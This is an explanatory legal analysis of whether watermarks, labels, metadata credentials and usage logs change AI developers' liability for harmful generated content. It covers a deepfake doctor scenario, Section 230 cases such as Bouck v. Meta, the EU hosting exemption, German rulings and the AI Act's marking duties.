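# Do Watermarks, Labels and Logs Shift Legal Responsibility Away from AI Developers?

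## What are provenance measures, and in what ways could they change who is liable?

Provenance measures are techniques that record or show where digital content came from. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio and video, have led some governments to require these measures by law. In the European Union, companies that launch such a system have had to mark its output since 2 August 2026, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). China and India also have labelling rules.

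Legislators wrote most of these rules to help people tell synthetic content from real content. But a mark that shows where a clip came from also matters when the clip harms someone and the victim wants to hold someone responsible. That might be the company that built the AI system, the person who used it, or the platform that showed the result. Marks and records could protect the company, shift responsibility to someone else, or give victims and regulators a new ground for action against the company. The outcome depends on what each measure records and how the law treats that record.

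### What the four measures record

The simplest measure is a visible label, a notice telling viewers or listeners that AI made or altered the content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for companies subject to the EU's AI Act, offers a standard icon. Companies that use their own design must include the letters "AI" in capitals. These labels don't identify the company or the user, but some others do name the company. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tells customers that they can ask for a visible OpenAI mark on an image.

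A metadata credential is origin information that travels with a file. The best-known standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a compatible tool makes an image, it records statements about the image's origin, its edits and any use of AI. It adds a hash, a short string that is computed from the content and changes if the content does, and signs the package with a private key belonging to the software or device. Anyone with a compatible app can then check whether anyone has altered the image or the statements.

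The credential therefore identifies the tool and, usually, the company behind it. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the documentation for its checking service, includes a sample result that lists the issuer as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC", the model as "gpt-image", and the time of creation to the second, but doesn't identify the user. C2PA leaves human identity out of its core standard, though optional extensions can add it, and OpenAI warns readers not to infer "a prompt, account, or individual creator" from a result. Uploading a file or taking a screenshot can also remove the metadata, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

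How much a credential should reveal is disputed. The Commission's Code encourages, but does not require, companies to record the name of the system, the name of the company and the time. WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026), a submission from a human rights group that works with video, argued for making information about tools and models mandatory while protecting by default any data that link back to individuals. Under either version, the credential identifies a system and its owner much more readily than it identifies a person.

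A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, in the pixels, sounds or choice of words, that a detector can find but people normally can't. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency NIST, says a watermark may encode only its own presence or may carry details such as a timestamp or a unique ID. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the secret key, which determines how the signal is embedded, from the message, a string of *k* bits that might hold a model ID, a user ID or a time. If the message is empty, the detector can only show whether a watermark is present. A message of *k* bits can distinguish 2^*k* cases, so 33 bits are enough to give every person alive a different number, although real designs add redundant bits so that the message survives editing.

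A watermark could identify the user, but companies have mostly had no obligation to make it do so. Under the voluntary commitments that leading AI firms made to the White House in 2023, their watermarks "need not include any identifying user information" (Srinivasan, 2024, *Detecting AI fingerprints*). Srinivasan adds that including user data would let someone trace content to its maker for liability reasons, but would harm privacy.

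Reading a watermark requires the right detector, because a detector generally recognises only the marks it was built to find. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, anyone can now check images, video and audio for SynthID, a watermark that Google shares with partners including OpenAI and NVIDIA. However, OpenAI's documentation shows that a positive SynthID result can come back with the model and the time left blank.

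A usage log is a company's record of who used its system, when, with what request and with what result. The company keeps it on its own servers, and outsiders see it only if the company agrees or a court or authority compels it. It is the one measure of the four that ordinarily identifies a user, or at least an account. The European Commission's Code uses "logging" more narrowly, to mean storing outputs so that the company can later check whether a given text came from its system. That kind of logging is optional and covers only output data, which is not enough to identify who made a clip. It creates no general commitment to keep prompts or records of user interactions.

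The marks that travel with a clip can at most identify the company, while the company keeps the record that can identify a person.

### A fake doctor and a useless pill

Suppose a business sells a supplement that doesn't work. It opens an account with a hosted video generator (one that runs on the operator's own servers), uploads footage of a well-known doctor, and asks for a clip of her recommending the supplement. It then posts the clip on a social network. People lose money buying the supplement, and the doctor's reputation suffers because patients and colleagues think she was paid to endorse it.

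This is mostly drawn from real cases. *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes how David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, found altered footage of himself on TikTok recommending a probiotic for the menopause. TikTok first told his university that the video broke no rules. By the time the platform banned the account, the most popular clip had more than 365,000 views. EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’: Doctor finds himself in AI-manipulated ad peddling food supplement* describes another British case, in which a fake of Dr Karan Rajan linked directly to TikTok's shop. Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* reports that scammers in Taiwan have used the identity of the glaucoma specialist Da-Wen Lu since at least 2022.

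The developer is the company that trained the video model. In EU law, the provider is the person or company that puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name. One company fills both roles in the example, but the roles are often separate, since a small firm can build a video service on someone else's model. The Code lets such a firm rely on a watermark supplied by the model's developer, but the firm is still responsible for whether its output is properly marked.

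The supplement seller is a deployer. The AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, apply that term to a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in "a personal non-professional activity". The social network is the host, the service that stores and shows what others upload. The buyers and the doctor are the victims. The buyers lost money because they believed the clip, while the doctor lost control of her face and voice whether or not anyone believed it.

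If a private individual with no stake in the supplement made the same clip at home, out of boredom or a grudge, and posted it, the harm would be the same, but the maker would be a private, non-professional user and so fall outside the EU's definition of a deployer. Real cases can fall between the two versions. The company whose products the fake Taylor-Robinson praised told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. But the company does pay people who bring in sales through links, and Full Fact found a blog explaining how to earn such money with deepfakes. Someone who makes clips at home for referral fees is hard to describe as non-professional.

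### Fines, damages and guilt

The clip could lead to a fine, a damages award or a criminal conviction, and a provenance measure may greatly affect one of these outcomes and have no effect on another. A regulator fines a company for breaking a rule, and the money goes to the government. The regulator often doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, so an unmarked video can violate a marking rule even if nobody watched it. Damages compensate someone for a loss, so the doctor or a buyer has to show the loss and connect it to the defendant. For a criminal conviction, a prosecutor usually has to prove intent or knowledge, and must meet a higher standard of proof than a civil court requires.

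Civil claims also differ in what the victim must prove about the defendant. Under fault-based liability, the victim must show that the defendant meant to do wrong or failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability drops that requirement, so a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product however careful it was. Secondary liability applies to a party that helped, enabled or failed to stop someone else's wrongdoing, and often depends on what that party knew.

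How much a watermark helps the company that applied it depends on the type of claim. Proof of diligent marking can help answer a claim of negligence. It helps less against a strict liability claim, which doesn't depend on whether the company was careful. In a secondary liability claim, the company's own records may provide evidence of the knowledge that the victim needs to prove.

### Six things a measure could do

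A label, credential, watermark or log has a legal effect only if a statute, regulator or court gives it one. There are six possible effects.

1. Full immunity. The law bars claims over the content because the company used the measure. The doctor's suit against the generator's operator would end once the operator showed that it had marked the clip.
2. A condition of immunity. The law protects the company only if it meets certain requirements, and marking is one of them. A company that fails to mark loses the protection, but it doesn't lose the case: the doctor still has to prove her claim.
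3. A defence or presumption in court. The company may argue that it followed the marking rules and so behaved properly, or the court may assume as much until the other side shows otherwise.
4. A mitigating factor. The company remains liable, but the regulator or judge lowers the penalty because it marked its output or kept good records.
5. Evidence pointing to another party. The measure changes what people can prove and leaves the legal rules alone. A log might tie the clip to the seller's account.
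6. A new duty whose breach creates liability. Once the law requires marking, a company that doesn't mark has committed a violation that didn't exist before. Whether a victim can sue over it, or only a regulator can act, depends on the statute.

Immunity, defences and mitigation reduce the company's legal exposure, and a new duty increases it. The effect of evidence is less clear. Evidence that ties the clip to the seller does not automatically clear the generator's operator, since the law can hold two parties responsible for the same harm.

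One rule can also have several of these effects at once. The AI Act imposes a duty to mark, enforced by fines. The European Commission lets companies that sign the Code rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate. Wilson Sonsini calls this a "presumption of compliance", which is stronger than the Code's own wording, under which adherence is not conclusive evidence. Relying on the Code helps a signatory show that it met the duty to mark, but doesn't determine whether it owes the doctor anything.

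### What each party would like to prove

Everyone in the example would want something different from the same technical facts.

| Party | From a watermark | From a label | From a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator's operator | That it marked the clip as the law requires | That viewers had fair warning | That the seller asked for the clip and broke the terms of use |
| Supplement seller | Preferably nothing, since a mark exposes the fake | That buyers knew the doctor wasn't really speaking | That the operator accepted the request without objection |
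| Private maker | That the mark identifies a tool and no person | That the clip was an open joke | That he had no plan to sell anything |
| Social network | That no readable mark reached it, so it had no reason to suspect the clip | That it passed the warning on, or that the uploader hid the clip's origin | That someone else made the clip |
| Doctor | That the clip is fake, and whose tool made it | That the maker knew it was fake, or concealed it | Who made it, and what the operator knew |
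| Buyers | That the endorsement never happened | That no notice appeared where they could see it | That the seller set out to deceive them |

Some of these hopes go beyond what the measures record. The doctor can use a watermark to show that the clip is synthetic, but OpenAI explains that a positive check does not identify who created the content or why. Whether the doctor can show that the clip is synthetic also depends on which generator the seller picked. OpenAI's checking tool handles still images and audio but can't yet examine video, EBU Spotlight notes, whereas Google's detector can. An operator also can't clear itself by showing that a clip lacks the operator's mark, because editing or compression may have destroyed it.

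Under the Code, a label tells people that content is artificial in origin and is not meant to inform them about its trustworthiness. The operator and the seller would both like "AI" in the corner of the screen to mean that buyers were not misled. But a buyer could see the label, assume that the doctor had licensed her likeness, and still believe that she endorses the pill. The doctor's own complaint may not depend on whether anyone was deceived. Companies that sign the Code accept that labelling does not exempt them from other laws, including any requirement to get the consent of the person depicted.

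The log is the record the operator most wants in evidence, but it could also be the one that most damages the operator's case. An entry showing that the seller's account typed the doctor's name and requested an endorsement is evidence against the seller. The same entry shows that the operator's system received a real person's name with a request to show her giving an endorsement, and produced the video anyway. If the log holds forty such requests from the same account, the doctor's lawyers will want to know who at the operator saw them, and when.

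## Do AI developers get the protection that platforms have for users' content?

In both the United States and the European Union, a service that stores other people's posts, like the social network in the supplement example, is often not liable for them. If the same protection covered the company running the video generator, the doctor's claim against that company could fail at the outset, whether or not the clip had a watermark. If the protection doesn't cover the company, adding a watermark can't change that.

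### Why hosts often escape liability

A social network can't read everything its users upload before it appears. If it were liable for every post the way a newspaper is for its articles, it would have good reason to delete anything risky or stop accepting posts. Under early American case law, online services that moderated content also risked more liability than those that didn't. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy screened its message boards. CompuServe, which hadn't reviewed the material at issue, had won a similar case in 1991.

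Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), a briefing from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), says the law makes companies and users responsible for their own online speech but not for the speech of others. The protection is broad, and a host generally keeps it even if it leaves a post up after a victim complains.

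Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law. Courts disagree about whether a claim over the use of someone's face counts as intellectual property, so in some parts of the country that exception alone might allow the doctor's claim to proceed.

### A prompt, an output and Section 230

Courts commonly apply a three-part test for Section 230 protection. The defendant must be an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and someone else must have created the content. Jess Miers, then at the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, set out this test in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023).

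A hosted video generator easily meets the first requirement. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Congressional Research Service explainer for members of Congress, gives a definition that covers any service through which more than one person can connect to a server. A developer that only publishes a model for people to run on their own machines fits that definition less clearly. The second requirement depends on how the victim frames the case. A defamation claim treats the company as a speaker, but a claim that the generator is dangerously designed might not. Miers listed product design suits among the threats to the protection.

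The third requirement is the hardest for AI companies. Section 230 covers only information from "another information content provider", and its definition of a provider includes anyone who is even "in part" responsible for creating or developing the material. The words "in part" mean that two parties can both be providers of the same content, so the generator's operator doesn't meet this requirement just by proving that the supplement seller asked for the clip.

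Under a literal reading of those words, a host could lose its protection by correcting a typo. Many courts instead ask whether the company made a "material contribution" to whatever makes the content unlawful. In the leading case, from 2008, the housing site Roommates.com required users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and filtered listings by the answers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to protect that part of the site. But it protected a blank "Additional Comments" box, even though some users wrote discriminatory things in it.

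The Congressional Research Service describes two other appeals court decisions with opposite outcomes. Google kept its protection when a page of search results wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a child indecency case, because Google had only removed spaces and changed the font in other people's text. Accusearch, a website that sold telephone records, lost its protection even though outside researchers had supplied the records, because the site had paid them to obtain confidential information.

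In the fake doctor example, the test gives different answers for different victims. Suppose the seller writes the whole script, including a false promise that the pill cures hot flushes, and the generator shows the doctor speaking it. The buyers are complaining about a promise the seller wrote, so the operator can argue with some force that it added nothing to the lie. But the doctor is complaining that she appears to say something she never said. The seller had the idea, but the model made the moving lips and the imitation of her voice, and there would be no fake endorsement without them.

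Section 230 could then block the buyers' claim but not the doctor's. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) cites *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data* as support for this kind of split. In that case, the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, stressed that judges must apply the statute separately to each claim and each piece of information.

If the seller types only "have her recommend this for the menopause", and the model writes the script and adds that nine in ten patients improved, the buyers also have a much better argument, because that figure came from the model alone. EFF would deny protection when an AI tool fabricates harmful content and allow it when the tool only gathers what others have published. It describes mixtures of the two as a grey area that courts should decide case by case.

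### Bouck v. Meta

In January 2026, American courts still hadn't decided whether Section 230 covers generative AI, according to *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026). On 24 March, a federal judge in California partly answered the question in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about scam advertisements.

The plaintiffs had bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock. Ads on Facebook and Instagram showed well-known finance figures apparently promoting investment groups. One was Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, who had no connection to the scheme. People who clicked on the ads ended up in WhatsApp groups, where fraudsters posing as advisers urged them to buy the stock. Its price then fell from $7.90 to 15 cents, and the plaintiffs put their losses at more than $300 million.

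The US District Court for the Northern District of California decided the case, as shown by the heading on its later ruling, *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026). Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers writing for the firm Katten, instead place the case in the Central District.

Meta had offered the scammers three advertising tools. Flexible Format chooses an ad's images, layout and placement. Dynamic Creative recombines pictures and text. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter images. According to the complaint, the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 variations of the ads featuring Subramanian.

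Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that all the offending content came from the scammers. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed. He reasoned that the ads were unlawful because of the false statements in them, and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Meta's software generated some of those statements. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces his opinion at length.

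Seeborg cited an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced that ad and others with new lines, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool wouldn't have produced such language without "inspiration from the scammers", but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta."

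This part of the ruling matters most for AI developers because it means that a user's request doesn't make everything in the response the user's content. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suggests in his blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that one could read the decision to mean that Section 230 doesn't cover anything new in a model's output, but might still cover verbatim copies of material from users or an index.

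Seeborg also had to decide whether Meta could have known about the fraud, since California law requires knowledge for aiding and abetting. Meta replied that automated systems did much of its ad review. He called this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software for that review. He added that Meta might have known even earlier, when a scammer asked the AI tool for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and absurd returns.

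*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog, objects that this reasoning treats general awareness of fraud as knowledge of a particular fraud, and penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none. Goldman also thinks the judge dealt superficially with the question of when a machine "knows" something. If other courts adopt Seeborg's view, though, a logged prompt could help prove what the company knew.

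The ruling is limited because it decided only a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge takes the complaint's allegations as true, so nobody has proved that Meta's AI wrote any of the ads that deceived these investors. The judge allowed claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud to proceed, but the case didn't get much further.

On the same day, Seeborg reached the opposite result on Section 230 in *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs, financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated in ads, sued over how Meta distributed the ads. He dismissed their complaint in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Goldman's post quotes his explanation that the scammers alone decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and fake their endorsements. The operator in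 the supplement example would surely cite that passage against the doctor. She could answer that the *Suddeth* plaintiffs complained about distribution, whereas she is suing the company whose model made the fake.

### What happened after the March ruling

On 11 June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* as well. The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped make the false statements, but that argument brought their case under a federal securities litigation statute, which bars large class actions under state law over false statements that lead people to buy listed shares. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiffs can try again in another form, though Goldman doubts they will.

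In July another judge in the same district followed this reasoning and dismissed two similar suits. *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that investors in two related cases had filed notices of appeal by early August. These appeals concern the securities statute, so the Ninth Circuit could decide them without discussing Section 230. The March reasoning therefore stands, but no other court has to follow it. The securities statute wouldn't be an obstacle for the supplement buyers, because they didn't buy shares.

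In a separate case about the design of social media, the Ninth Circuit held on 10 August that companies must wait until the trial court proceedings end before appealing the loss of a Section 230 argument (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses*, 2026). Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt, called this a huge deal because, in his view, Section 230 was valuable mainly for ending bad cases as early as possible. The ruling makes a doubtful Section 230 defence more expensive, because an AI company that loses the argument in the western states would now have to go through the rest of the case, including demands for its internal records, before an appeals court considered it.

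### The argument that a model is only a tool

Miers made the fullest case for protecting AI companies in her 2023 article. She argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it and that it builds its answers from text other people wrote. She compared it to the blank comments box on Roommates.com. She also pointed to rulings that protected search engines for autocomplete and for the snippets under their results, even though software had assembled the words. When a reader asked about output that isn't a remix of existing text, Miers conceded that the remix argument wasn't her strongest. She said her best argument was that the user who writes the prompt creates the content.

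She also worried that, without protection, a hostile user could get a model to produce something unlawful and then sue over it, and that small developers couldn't afford to defend themselves. She thought companies might also stop building safeguards if the safeguards didn't help them in court.

By January 2026 Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, had changed her mind about the current law. In Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), she describes chatbots as tightly controlled systems that express their developers' editorial framing. She argues that this makes the companies "at least partial 'creators'" of the output, so Section 230 does not protect them. She still thinks it is hard to justify holding a company liable when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards, and she expects generative AI will eventually need its own immunity.

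Others still defend the tool argument. Baran and colleagues say a generative tool works the same way whatever the user's purpose, so it should count as neutral, as ranking software does. They also warn that if a court treats the company as the creator of an ad rather than a helper, the company could face direct claims, some of which, such as false advertising under federal law, require no proof of intent. Claims for helping usually require proof of knowledge. Goldman said in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* that he sees *Bouck* and *Forrest v. Meta* as outliers. *Forrest*, a 2024 ruling, let an Australian mining magnate sue over fake cryptocurrency ads.

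The comparison with ranking software has a weakness, because a generator can add falsehoods that weren't in the user's prompt. Software that ranks ads doesn't change their wording, so any false claim was already there when the advertiser uploaded the ad. A generator can add false claims even if it treats every user identically. Identical treatment therefore shows that the company didn't single out scammers for help, but not that someone else wrote the words. The tool argument is much stronger when the user supplied everything false in the output and the model only polished it.

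Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, has also said that it won't protect ChatGPT's maker when ChatGPT creates the content at issue. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues, in a paper that Reason quotes, that if a chatbot invents a libel and its maker is immune, the victim has no one to sue. This is less of a concern in the supplement example, because the doctor could sue the seller if she can find him.

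AI companies' conduct suggests that they don't expect much from the Section 230 defence. In December 2023 the Congressional Research Service described two defamation suits over AI output and noted that no defendant had yet raised the defence in either. A commentator quoted in Fortune (2025) made the same observation about a case against the chatbot company Character.AI. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google over false claims by its former chatbot Bard, including accusations of sexual assault. The judge said that the early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), which doesn't mention Section 230.

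### The hosting exemption in the EU

The EU protects hosts through Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, its main law on online intermediaries. A host isn't liable for illegal content it stores for a user if it doesn't know the content is illegal, or if it quickly removes or blocks the content once it knows. Under American law, a host can usually ignore a complaint without losing its protection. In the EU, a host could lose its protection if it answered a well-founded complaint by finding nothing wrong, which is how TikTok first answered Taylor-Robinson's university.

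The exemption covers the storage of information that a user provides, at the user's request. In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, Chuqi Feng, a doctoral researcher in Munich, argues that a generator's output doesn't fit this definition, because the user neither provides it nor asks the company to store it. Feng concludes that the exemption doesn't apply directly to companies that provide generators. A company that also runs a public gallery of its users' creations might qualify as a host for the gallery, but the doctor could still sue over the making of the clip.

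The host must also play a neutral role. Under the Act's preamble, the exemption covers services that process users' information in a merely technical and automatic way, but not those that take an active role giving them knowledge of the information or control over it. The automatic processing must be of information that users supply, and the preamble excludes information that comes from the service itself. This weakens any argument that an AI generator qualifies because it is entirely automatic.

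Even services that do store users' content have less protection than they used to. *Russmedia*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 2 December 2025, concerned an ad on a Romanian marketplace site. An unknown person had posted a woman's photographs and phone number and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The site removed the ad within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

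The Court held that the marketplace was itself responsible under data protection law for the personal data in the ad. Before publishing ads with sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, it had to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. It couldn't use the hosting exemption, which was then in an older directive, to avoid those duties. The ruling didn't depend on whether the marketplace had been neutral.

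It is unclear how much *Russmedia* would help the doctor. Her face and voice are personal data, but a clip of her praising a menopause pill doesn't obviously reveal anything sensitive about her, so the duty to check before publication may not apply. However, the Court's refusal to let the exemption override data protection law isn't limited to sensitive data. If a marketplace that merely published someone else's ad can't rely on the exemption against a data protection claim, a company whose system made the fake is unlikely to be able to.

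### Who answers for the output in Germany?

If a company loses the hosting exemption, its liability depends on ordinary national law, which German courts have begun to apply to AI output. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a copyright case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics from nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts.

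OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the output because they had asked for it. The court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data, it was responsible for the models' design and for their memorising the lyrics, and the models determined what the output contained. The judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it, and OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

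The ruling is harder to apply to the doctor's case. A user who asks for song lyrics contributes almost nothing to the answer, but the supplement seller uploaded footage of the doctor and asked for a lie about her, so an operator could argue that the user determined the content. GEMA also lost a separate claim that wrongly attributing altered lyrics to their authors violated personality rights, which are closer than copyright to what the doctor would rely on.

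A 2026 decision from the same court is more useful to her because it concerns false statements. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, though none of the pages they cited made those connections. The court issued a temporary injunction and treated Google as a direct infringer because the summaries were Google's own content, according to a July report on Techdirt.

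Feng instead proposes an approach closer to the law on hosts. On this view, the provider doesn't commit the infringement, because the system generates the output autonomously and the provider can't foresee each result. The provider is liable only if it negligently breaches a duty of care, which covers reasonable steps to prevent infringing output and steps to stop it from happening again.

How much the company must do depends mainly on what it knows. Under Feng's proposal, most services would get that knowledge from notices from rights-holders or trusted third parties, while riskier applications would require active monitoring. A developer that supplies its model to other businesses or releases it openly would have no duty to find out about specific infringements or filter output.

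German case law offers some precedent for this. The Federal Court of Justice treats a search engine as directly responsible for its autocomplete suggestions, but a victim generally can't get an order to stop a violation until the company knows about it. Under Feng's scheme, the firm running the video service might owe the doctor nothing for the first clip but a good deal for the second if she had complained in between. If the firm had built its service on another company's model, that company would probably owe her nothing. The reasoning in the two Munich cases is less favorable to operators, since a company that counts as the author of a statement can't easily blame the user for it.

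### Does a watermark make the content the company's own?

In the EU, the operator of the video generator probably has no hosting exemption for the clip. In the US, its claim to Section 230 protection is weak if the model added the falsehood and stronger if the seller wrote everything false. Marking the clip doesn't change either position, because neither Section 230 nor Article 6 protects companies in return for marking what they generate. US copyright law does attach technical conditions to a safe harbour for hosts, but that safe harbour also covers only material that users have chosen to store.

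A watermark could still affect the argument about whose content the clip is. In *Bouck*, the investors had to allege that the ads came from Meta's AI tools, and Meta could have disputed that later. A readable Meta watermark on the ads would have been evidence for that allegation. Similarly, if the video carried a mark naming the operator, the doctor would know whom to sue, and the operator would find it hard to deny that its system produced the video.

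But the watermark doesn't show who wrote the script. It would appear whether the seller typed every word or the model made up the figure about nine in ten patients, and under the material contribution test that difference could decide the buyers' case. A camera maker's logo on a photograph doesn't make the company the photographer, and an operator could fairly say the same about its watermark. The operator could add that the law required the mark, so a court shouldn't treat it as a sign that the operator adopted the clip as its own statement. Similarly, an AI company listed as "issuer" in a metadata credential vouches for the record of the file's origin, not for anything the doctor appears to say. The doctor's lawyers would need the prompt to show what the model added.

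The social network is in a different position because it made neither the clip nor the watermark. Villanueva considers a platform's case for Section 230 strongest when a user makes a fake with an outside tool and posts it, even if the platform fails to label it. The case is weaker when the platform's own chatbot tells users whether a video is real, since that answer is new information from the platform. If the network's chatbot found no watermark in the clip and told a buyer that the doctor was really speaking, the network could probably still rely on Section 230 for the clip. But it would struggle to argue that someone else had provided the chatbot's answer.

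## Does following the EU's marking rules protect a provider?

The EU's AI Act requires the operator of the video generator to mark the fake doctor clip. Marking it properly protects the operator from a fine for leaving it unmarked but gives little other protection. No provision of the Act makes a clip lawful because it is marked, and the preamble includes a caution against that conclusion.

### Who marks and who labels

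Article 50 of the Act requires providers to mark AI output and deployers to label some of it. The provider must mark its system's audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and must make sure that people can detect the output as artificial. The deployer must tell people, in a way they can see or hear, when it has used AI to make a deepfake, and must label AI text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest.

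A provider that marks its output but offers no means of detecting the marks has not complied with the marking rules, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act. Article 50 of the Act, as quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), also requires the provider's methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible".

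The European Commission exempts some uses of AI from marking, including spellchecking, noise reduction and translation, because they don't substantially change what the user put in. Realistic speech in a specific person's voice and realistic video of events that never happened do need a mark, and the doctor's clip contains both.

The marking duty applies to AI systems, meaning finished services, and not directly to the general-purpose models they are built on. A company that trains a model and leaves others to build services on it therefore has no marking duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages it to build marking into the model. A firm that builds its video service on such a model and relies on the developer's watermark must still show that the watermark meets the legal standard. If the Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, its developer has a separate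 duty to reduce that risk, and marking can be one of the measures it takes to do so.

People must be able to notice the deployer's label without any special tool by the time they first see the content, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's watermark. The duty to label applies even if the deployer didn't mean to deceive anyone. The Commission treats content as a deepfake if it closely resembles a real or plausible person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic or truthful to some of the people likely to see it. Its examples include an AI-generated celebrity in an advertisement.

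Under the Act, a deployer can leave the label off text that has undergone editorial control or proper human review, provided someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission adds that the identity and contact details of the responsible person or company should be public. This is the only exception in Article 50 that lets a party avoid a label by accepting responsibility, and it applies to the publisher, not to the company whose system generated the text. It also doesn't cover video, so the supplement seller couldn't avoid labelling the clip by accepting responsibility for it.

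### Fines and enforcement so far

The labelling duty has applied to all deployers since 2 August 2026. Only the marking duty had a grace period, which covered systems already on the market and ended on 2 December. Content made before 2 August doesn't need a mark or label, except for public-interest text published after that date.

Breaking either duty can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower limit applies, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover would risk at most €60,000. When setting the fine, the authority has to consider factors such as how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate.

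The authority in charge depends on the kind of system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that form part of a very large online platform. National authorities handle most of the rest. For a single clip, the AI Office could therefore examine the company that runs the generator while a national authority examines the supplement seller.

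Enforcement is at an early stage. Brinsa, a commentator on AI governance, reports in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (2026) that enforcement priorities were on the agenda when the AI Board, which brings together the member states, met on 17 September. Poland's AI enforcement office began work on 28 October, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The office can inspect companies, order them to correct a breach or stop using a system, and fine them. The article, published on the day the grace period ended, reports no fines imposed for unmarked content.

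The doctor could complain to an authority, because the Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach do so. A complaint wouldn't get her any money, and the AI Office may use information from an investigation only for the purposes of the Act. The Office can also close a case without finding a breach if the company offers commitments and the Office makes them binding. If it finds a breach, it must publish the decision and name the company, so the doctor's lawyers could at least read the decision.

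### What signing the Code brings

A provider that wants more certainty can sign the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 June. *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note by the law firm Morais Leitão, reports that the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July and that the AI Board endorsed that assessment the next day. By 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some of the 103 may have no marking duty, because companies that only supply models or detection tools can also sign.

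If a company signs the Code, the European Commission and national authorities will focus their supervision on whether it has carried out the Code's measures. The Code is voluntary, but it is becoming the standard even for companies that refuse to sign. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own methods with the Code and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their systems.

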